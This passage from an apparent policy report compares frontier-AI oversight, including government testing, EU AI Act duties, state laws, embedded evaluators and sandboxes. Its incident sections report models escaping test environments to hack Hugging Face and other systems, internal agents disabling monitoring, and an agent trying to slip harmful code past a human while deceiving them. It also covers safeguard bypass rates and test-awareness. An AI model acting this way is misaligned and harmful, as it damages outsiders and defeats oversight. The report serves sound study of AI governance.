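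OpenAI confirmed the request and described the first users as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies. Approving each customer would give the government much more control than receiving a list.

Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, had not crossed OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber risk. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI released the models more widely in July, so the request delayed broad access by a few weeks at most. The public can't tell whether the extra testing found anything.

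The US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released the model. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter imposing them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut out everyone, not just foreign nationals, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

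The order rested on Amazon's report rather than on a government test. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is a strong argument that the reported bypass added little danger, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, noted that Anthropic said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position.

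Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests, and says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker who can keep trying could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. The new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

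According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published this judgement. If Anthropic's account is correct, the Commerce Department's testers thought well even of the safeguards that the department's order had called into question, though they may have reached that view only after the order.

On 26 June, officials allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The controls ended four days later, but Anthropic restored the model only to US organisations that the government had approved, Newsday reported. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable.

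*Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that a government that intervenes in releases should at least follow a predictable process, because companies need to know what standard to meet. It also warns that regulatory capture could leave only a few models able to pass. The article discloses that the company's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board, but its argument for predictability doesn't depend on who was right about Fable.

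### The unpublished framework

After officials completed the voluntary framework in August, one of them said that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

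In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished, and there is no known report of its publication since.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A public benchmark would show hostile governments what American officials fear most. It would also let developers train a model to do badly on the benchmark's tasks, so that it stayed below the threshold while remaining just as dangerous. But these reasons don't apply to the review procedure. Officials could say how long a review takes, how they choose trusted partners and what happens if a developer disagrees, without revealing any test questions.

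The NRC did something similar for NuScale. It let outsiders comment on a draft of its review standard, then published the standard before the company applied. Under the AI framework, a company that hasn't been in the talks can't prepare for the process, and the public can't judge whether the process is strict enough.

### The US centre's money, leadership and independence

CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). NuScale alone paid the NRC slightly more than that in total, over years of early talks about one reactor design. CAISSI has agreements with five of the world's largest AI developers, which release new models several times a year.

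The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, approved the May agreements but resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director, and other staff have left too.

Developers' products are getting harder to test because more and more of them are agents, which carry out long series of steps without a person approving each one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such tests, told the AP that older methods check only the final result, such as whether the agent booked the right flight. To find out whether the agent did something harmful along the way, testers have to examine every step, which takes far more time.

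The centre has stopped publishing research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its public reports on the safety of AI systems had ended. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Developers also have reason to want a stronger centre, because if it can't finish its tests in time or explain its results, officials may rely instead on a report from a developer's competitor, as happened with Fable.

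Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could soften a finding to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president would bring the centre more influence and perhaps more funding.

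Both could be true, and the critics' concern is more serious now that the centre no longer publishes its reports. Researchers used to be able to compare those reports with other tests of the same model. Now nobody outside government could tell if a manager had removed a result. An informal reporting line also leaves fewer records than a formal one, so political influence could be as hard to trace as Biogen's influence on the FDA.

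The UK institute is better funded and continues to publish, but it isn't fully independent either, because it belongs to a ministry that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. Neither country has given its testers the legal protection from ministers that many financial and nuclear regulators have.

The centre's role is also becoming less clear. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September calls for outside auditors but, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, creates no new regulatory requirements. Government testers still have a clear advantage over private auditors because they can use classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers.

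### What a developer gains

That classified knowledge is also the best reason for a developer to take part. A company can hire excellent hackers and biologists, but it may not be allowed to know which details of a weapon are secret, or to build a test around them. Government testers can tell it that a model reveals something dangerous without explaining exactly why. They may also find ordinary faults, like those in ChatGPT Agent, before criminals do.

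A developer that takes part also learns of official concerns while it can still change the launch. OpenAI knew before GPT-5.6 came out that the White House wanted a limited release, so it could plan for one. Anthropic, by contrast, had to withdraw a product that customers were already using. But cooperation doesn't guarantee a launch without government intervention. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years when the Commerce Department acted.

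Anthropic responded by promising officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside government evaluators, and a significant amount of computing power. This would help a centre with $10 million a year do better tests, but it would also make the centre more dependent on a company it examines. The centre could limit that dependence by choosing its own tests and using the company's staff only to operate the model.

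Government testing offers smaller legal benefits than an EU sandbox or written guidance from the FCA. A developer that completes it gets no licence and no promise that officials won't act later. Nothing in the order or in NIST's announcements protects the developer if a user causes harm with the model.

### What follows from a bad result

No published rule covers what happens if testers find that a model is dangerous. NIST says that its agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so the testers would presumably start by talking to the developer. The developer can fix the problem, limit who gets the model, postpone the release or go ahead anyway.

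If a company released a model despite a failed test, the US government would have to respond with powers designed for other purposes. The Fable order shows that it can, in practice, use export controls to take a model off the market. It can also stop buying from the company. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using its products. The dispute did not involve a failed test, but a developer with government customers will remember it when officials make a request. The UK government has fewer options. It can try to persuade the company or publish the test results.

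These powers give developers mixed incentives. A company that fears an export ban has good reason to show officials its model early. But if it thinks a bad test result could lead to a ban, it also has reason to delay handing over the model or to present it in the best light. The FCA's pre-application meetings create the same problem on a smaller scale. Officials could reduce the incentive to delay or present the model favorably by saying in advance which findings would lead to restrictions and how a developer could get them lifted.

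The NRC's refusal of Oklo's reactor was much harsher than anything that has happened to GPT-5.6, but Oklo knew why it had failed and how to apply again. Anthropic got its model back after 18 days of negotiation, with a stricter classifier and new promises to the government. Other developers still can't look up what they would have to do in the same position.

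## Reports to regulators and independent assessors inside AI companies

The EU doesn't license frontier models either, but it publishes requirements for their developers. A developer must notify the European Commission about a sufficiently powerful model and, if it has signed a voluntary code, send a safety report by the day of release. Several US states also require reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside researchers work inside their companies, where they can examine models long before release.

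### Notifying the EU's AI Office

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A company can estimate this number by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), then by six. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

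Suppose a company called Maren is training its first model of this size. On 4 January 2027 it works out that the model will cross the threshold. It then has two weeks to notify the Commission, whose AI Office enforces these duties. The deadline can pass before training ends, because companies plan their computing in advance. Maren can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

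The next steps come from the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A signatory writes a safety framework, which explains how it tests its models and how much risk it will accept. It also writes a report on each model, with the test results and its reasons for considering the model safe enough to release. If Maren signs the code and plans to release its model on 1 March, it has the following deadlines.

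| Latest date | What Maren must do |
|---|---|
| 18 January | Notify the Commission |
| 15 February | Adopt its safety framework, within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release |
| 22 February | Give the AI Office the framework, within five business days of adopting it |
| 1 March | Give the AI Office the model report, by the time of release |
| 22 March | Deliver the full model report, if it sent an interim one and the office accepts that it is acting in good faith |

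Maren doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. The FDA gets 30 days to stop a drug trial, while the AI Office may receive Maren's report on launch day. Signatories to the code are expected to use independent outside evaluators, which partly makes up for this. But a company can skip this step if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators.

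Maren can also talk to the AI Office earlier. The Commission's guidelines encourage developers to stay in informal contact with the office during training. If Maren asked in January whether its tests for biological risks were thorough enough, it would still have time to run more. However, the office has no deadline for answering, and its informal views don't protect Maren the way the FCA's written guidance protects firms.

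### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The Commission can now send a developer a binding request for information. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The AI Office can first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer, which may settle the matter informally. If documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code.

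If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The US government had to use export controls to take Claude Fable 5 off the market, but the Commission has powers written for this purpose, which developers can read before deciding how to launch a model.

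The Act is weaker on models that a company uses only internally, because its duties mainly concern models that reach the EU market. Such models can still harm outsiders. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated testing environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

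### What US states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, so it wouldn't cover Maren. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states define large developers by the same $500 million revenue threshold. The table shows the main reporting duties of these developers alongside the EU notification.

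| Law | What the developer must report | When | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model that meets the systemic-risk threshold | Within two weeks of meeting it or learning that it will | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | A new model's intended uses, with a summary of its risk assessments | Before or at release | The public | $1 million per violation |
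| SB 53 | A summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The same office, or a suitable authority in an emergency | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | A new model's intended uses, with a summary of its risk assessments | Before or at release | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
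| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | Within 72 hours | An office in New York's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither state gets time to examine a model before release, because a developer can publish its report when it releases the model. The reports can still change what a company does, because staff have to write down the risks they found, and journalists or investors may ask why the company went ahead. Under SB 53, California can also penalise a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, though this gives the developer a reason to promise less.

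The summaries of internal risks are the most unusual part of SB 53. California could have learned from them about dangerous agents that OpenAI had not yet released, but only if OpenAI itself had recognised the danger. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an independent audit. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits, a stronger incentive than government testers can offer. But certifiers that depend on developers for business might compete by being lenient, like the factory-paid auditors in Gujarat.

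The version of AB 1405 that California's Assembly passed in 2025 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would let the public report misconduct by auditors. It wouldn't require any developer to hire an auditor.

### The White House accord

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes further on auditing than these state laws. The six companies that signed it promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, Reuters reported, citing a White House statement.

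By 31 December each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It should also announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

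An auditor normally checks a company against a standard, but the companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Each auditor may therefore start by checking whatever it and the company agree on, which would make the results hard to compare. The companies also choose the auditors, and the accord would be more convincing if someone else assigned them or repeated some of their work, as in the Gujarat experiment.

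Deadlines make the accord easier to check. By January the public can ask each company to name its auditor, whereas in September nobody could have said whether a company was late.

### Why assessors want to work inside a company

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests just before release come too late to catch some of the worst risks. It gives three reasons. A model can cause harm while the company is using it internally. The danger may also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring systems watch every agent. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

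The Hugging Face attack supports the first two reasons, because it happened during internal testing. Afterwards, two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from another organisation investigated at OpenAI. They spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. A longer stay would give assessors more time to read the records themselves.

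### The four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through training. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for doing well on tasks. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
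|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports, after possible redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, after redactions |
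| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and selected tests | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | How models work internally, to find faults during training | Internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work continues |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes the terms of its work inside OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December. They accept no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. They can read a model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

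Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, which is a serious limit because outsiders know least about these models. It will instead give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can question OpenAI's management, but customers and governments won't learn the findings unless someone discloses them.

Apollo has more time, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. It will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining safeguards, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether models have done this in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI provides the tools and computing power. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the team may publicly explain the limits of its work.

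thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. OpenAI may also redact confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find a record of it, the public will learn only that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

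Goodfire's work looks less like an independent assessment because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. thezvi compares it to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Such work can improve a model's safety while giving outsiders little evidence about whether the model is safe.

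### Whether this is employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". The agreements give them considerably less. No assessor can read the staff's Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

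Critics also object that OpenAI approves individual assessors and negotiates different terms with each organisation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, notes that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote. According to thezvi, none of the four projects is mainly meant to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

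OpenAI replies that no standard exists for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A company also has good reasons to screen people who will handle unreleased models and trade secrets. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, from which assessors can learn far more than they could by sending questions to a finished model.

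Employees may still hesitate to speak freely. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon. Whether or not the firings were justified, other staff now have a reason to check with a manager before answering an assessor's questions.

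Assessors also have an incentive to be gentle, since an organisation that hopes to return may soften its criticism even if it takes no money. Transluce and OpenAI, for instance, intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't finalised the details.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has so far given one assessor much broader access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish assessments without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

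UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for outside assessors, and METR is the only organisation at the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, does narrower reviews at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator and says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine.

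These terms come closer to employee-like access than OpenAI's, mainly because METR controls what it publishes. But this is Anthropic's own description, and METR's reports will be better evidence of how the arrangement works. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison fits the daily access, but a bank supervisor has legal powers to demand records and order changes, while METR can only publish what it finds.

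### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day the company announced its four assessors. The state claims OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a large part of the community. No court has ruled on either claim.

Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that the attack happened, but the court has yet to decide whether the company acted unlawfully. A company spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that the company has strengthened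 its safeguards since the attack.

The complaint also refers to more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint alleges that in one case, in June 2026, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

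The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted a million misled customers as separate violations, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made through unlawful conduct. An order to change how it tests agents could affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

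A lawsuit has some advantages over a voluntary assessment. A judge can hear both sides, force a company to hand over documents and issue a binding order. But the state filed this lawsuit four months after the attack, and a ruling could take years. The lawsuit may also discourage openness, because Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. Compulsory incident reporting reduces this problem, because a company that stayed quiet to avoid a lawsuit would be breaking the reporting law.

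### How reporting and auditing differ from advice

Suppose Maren's new model can carry out most steps of a cyberattack, and its safeguards block 98% of attempts to make it do so. Maren wants to know whether it can release the model.

If Maren sends the AI Office a report, the office learns about the problem but doesn't have to respond before the release. An independent assessor can check whether the safeguards block 98% of attempts, and may find a technique that defeats them. But neither Transluce nor METR can decide on the Commission's behalf whether the remaining 2% is acceptable under the AI Act. A lawsuit could settle whether Maren broke the law, but only after the company had released the model and perhaps caused harm.

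Of these arrangements, only advice lets Maren ask its question and get an official answer. Drug companies get this kind of advice when they ask the FDA about a trial design and receive written minutes. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, but not which safeguards would be enough. Informal contact with the EU's AI Office comes closer to this kind of advice, because Maren can ask about its safeguards while it can still change them.

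The AI Office could make this contact more useful by answering specific questions in writing within a fixed time. It would need enough experts to do so, and would have to keep the right to revise an answer if new tests revealed a greater danger. It could also publish the general part of each answer for other developers with the same question.

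## How frontier AI differs in product risk, market entry and scale of harm

A regulator could answer Maren's question in writing without running a test. The supervised test is harder to apply to frontier AI. It works in finance because the product has a stated use, the firm needs permission to sell it, and a cap can limit customers' losses. A frontier model meets these conditions only partly or not at all.

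### Product risk

Frontier developers already learn about their products much as sandbox firms do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes gradual release to groups of users as one of the main ways developers have discovered what their models can and can't do. Users found, for example, that a model often solves problems better when asked to reason step by step. The FCA expected to learn from real customers in the same way when it proposed a small trial of automated investment advice. A supervised trial of a frontier model could therefore reveal things that laboratory tests miss.

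Deciding what to look for is difficult when testing a frontier model. Keystone promised to sell a home within 90 days, so the firm and the FCA could agree on a measure of success before the test began. A frontier model, by contrast, might draft a contract, advise a patient or find a flaw in a bank's software, and neither the developer nor the regulator can list all its uses. Anderljung and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to test for every task a model might be good at.

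A small trial will also miss rare uses. Suppose one person in a million would think of using Maren's model to attack a water company. A random group of 1,000 users has about a 0.1% chance of including such a person, but a release to 100 million people would reach about 100 of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a company can discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it to a million people. That is a good argument for learning from real use, but it also suggests that a trial of normal sandbox size would teach the regulator much less about a frontier model than about a loan.

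A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more data and computing power. Particular skills can improve suddenly, though researchers dispute this. Customers can also make a released model more capable by training it on their own data or connecting it to new tools. A test result therefore applies only to one version of a model with one set of tools. Upstart's no-action letter had the same limitation, so this difference from fintech is partly one of degree. But Upstart's model only assessed loans, whereas an update to a frontier model can add a skill that nobody thought to test.

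A clearer difference is when the risk begins. Keystone could harm customers only once it started serving them, but a frontier model can cause harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack to its research environment, where it had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company has no plans to release the model, and that contractors used Anthropic's models for eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. A scheme that began shortly before a public launch would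 miss both the unreleased model and the contractors' chats.

EU sandboxes can start earlier, during development. But a developer that keeps a model in its own laboratory has little legal reason to join one, because the AI Act exempts most of that research (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *Testbed Europe*, 2026).

### When a test causes the harm

Fintech tests can also hurt people, so the FCA requires refunds and spare capital. The people at risk are usually customers who agreed to take part. In the summer of 2026, however, AI models under test reached the systems of outsiders who had not consented to the tests.

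OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that a security incident had occurred during a model evaluation. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported similar incidents on 30 July. A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a third case, described in its *Incident Report* (2026).

| Tester | How models reached outside systems | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They broke out of an isolated test environment | They entered Hugging Face's systems and reached other companies' environments |
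| Anthropic, using tests built by a partner | The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake | They gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents |
| AISI | Staff had deliberately allowed internet access | They took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations |

AISI had set seven models a hacking challenge, with 122 runs in total. The 19 unsanctioned actions came from 10 of these runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented it.

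These incidents are strong evidence that a test can endanger outsiders, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the testers had switched off safeguards that customers normally can't remove and the models were trying to solve hacking exercises. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, which may have pushed the agent to search more widely. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

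The testers were often slow to notice what had happened. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar criticised Anthropic for missing an April incident for about three months and reviewing its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. In August, Anthropic found another incident, from January. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, and a later, wider search covered 481 million.

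The same investigation found a problem with interpreting the tests. In Anthropic's incidents, models behaved badly while describing the real world as a test, whereas Apollo Research worries that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, and Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

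Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to know whether they would harm a real company. Anthropic also says that it saw no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release checks, and that designing tests which represent real use remains an open research problem.

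Testers have to balance realism against safety. If they disconnect a model from the internet, it can't attack strangers, but they learn less about what it would do with a connection. Restoring its safeguards also makes the test safer, but testers then learn less about what the model could do if an attacker got around them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the conditions the company now sets for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should normally block internet access, check that the task has a solution, tell the model which systems are off limits, and watch each run so that they can stop it. These conditions resemble an FCA testing plan, which also sets limits and safeguards and provides for ending a test early.

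But in finance the regulator sets the conditions for the firm, whereas in these AI tests the firm sets them for its testers. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents and resumed them under the new conditions. The pause was sensible because the tests had proved dangerous, but it also shows that a voluntary tester can lose access to a model just when outsiders most want to know whether it is safe.

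### Market entry

Like start-ups, frontier developers often face existing rules that fit their products badly, and an official may object after launch, as happened with Claude Fable 5. Large companies do join schemes when they need the help, as several banks did with the FCA's AI Live Testing.

A sandbox also gives a start-up things that a frontier developer already has or doesn't need. Keystone's restricted licence let it serve its first customers, and young UK firms found it easier to raise money once the FCA had accepted them into its sandbox. OpenAI already has customers and investors, and it needs no licence to release a model. The EU doesn't oblige any company to enter a sandbox either. Maren couldn't create an informal trial stage by calling its release a "beta", because under the AI Act even a free product can count as being on the market.

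Developers would need another reason to participate, and better security is the one with the most evidence behind it. Anthropic says that US and UK government testers "materially improved the security of our systems", and OpenAI fixed flaws that the testers found in ChatGPT Agent. Executive Order 14409 also allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

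Predictability could matter more. The government would spend little money by publishing in advance which findings would lead officials to restrict a model, but doing so would limit their freedom to respond to dangers they hadn't foreseen. They could keep that freedom by reserving the right to act on new evidence and explaining what had changed.

Protection from fines would be worth far more to a frontier developer than to a small firm. The EU's protection could save Velda at most €60,000, whereas a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million for breaching its duties on general-purpose models. Similar protection would give such a company a strong incentive to join a sandbox, but it would also be risky, because the threat of a large fine is one of the few reasons the company has to be careful. Any protection should therefore cover only faults that the developer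 disclosed. It should also leave outsiders free to sue, although The Regulatory Review reports that some critics of the EU's sandboxes object that continuing liability discourages developers from joining.

Governments could also require testing before they buy a model. This would give developers that want public contracts a reason to take part, but a company that sells mainly to consumers could ignore it. Only a legal duty to take part would remove the need for an incentive.

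### Review time and release pace

Any incentive also has to outweigh what a developer loses by delaying a release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into an index of models' capabilities. Models that have led this index held first place for a median of seven weeks.

The table compares this lead with the US access period, in both the final order and the earlier draft, and with two procedures from other industries.

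| Procedure | Length | Length relative to a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| US government access under the final order | Up to 30 days | 0.6 times |
| FDA pre-submission for a medical device, from request to meeting | About 75 days | 1.5 times |
| US government access under the earlier draft | Up to 90 days | 1.8 times |
| FCA sandbox, from application to the end of the test | 9–10 months | About 6 times |

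Suppose Maren finishes a model that would lead the index for 49 days if released immediately. If Maren waits 30 days for a review and its rivals don't, its lead shrinks to 19 days. If it waits 75 days, a rival overtakes the model 26 days before Maren can release it.

This calculation probably exaggerates the cost. Maren could ask for advice while it was still training the model, just as a device maker keeps working while it waits for the FDA. The US window can also overlap with the company's own final tests. A model keeps earning money after it loses first place on an index. If every developer had to wait equally long, Maren would lose much less of its lead, but a voluntary scheme can't ensure an equal wait.

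The pace of release is a serious obstacle to a full sandbox test. By the time a regulator had followed a model for six months and read the exit report, several newer models might have replaced it. Sending developers written questions early in development would fit their timetable much better, but officials would still need to check the finished model because some capabilities appear late in development.

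A very short final check has its own risks. Each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the company missed one incident when it first searched its records. Testers can run many copies of a model at once, but this gives them more records to examine. A government centre with few staff might finish its tests within 30 days without understanding the results.

### Scale of harm

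The exposure cap would be the most useful part of a fintech sandbox for frontier AI if it worked there. It limits the total loss to the number of customers times the most each can lose, so regulators don't need to know how likely the product is to fail, which they rarely know for a new AI model.

The cap does work for some uses. Suppose Maren gives 1,000 people an assistant that can shop online, and sets a spending limit of €200 per person. If the assistant wastes all the money, the users lose €200,000. Maren can set that amount aside before the test and refund everyone.

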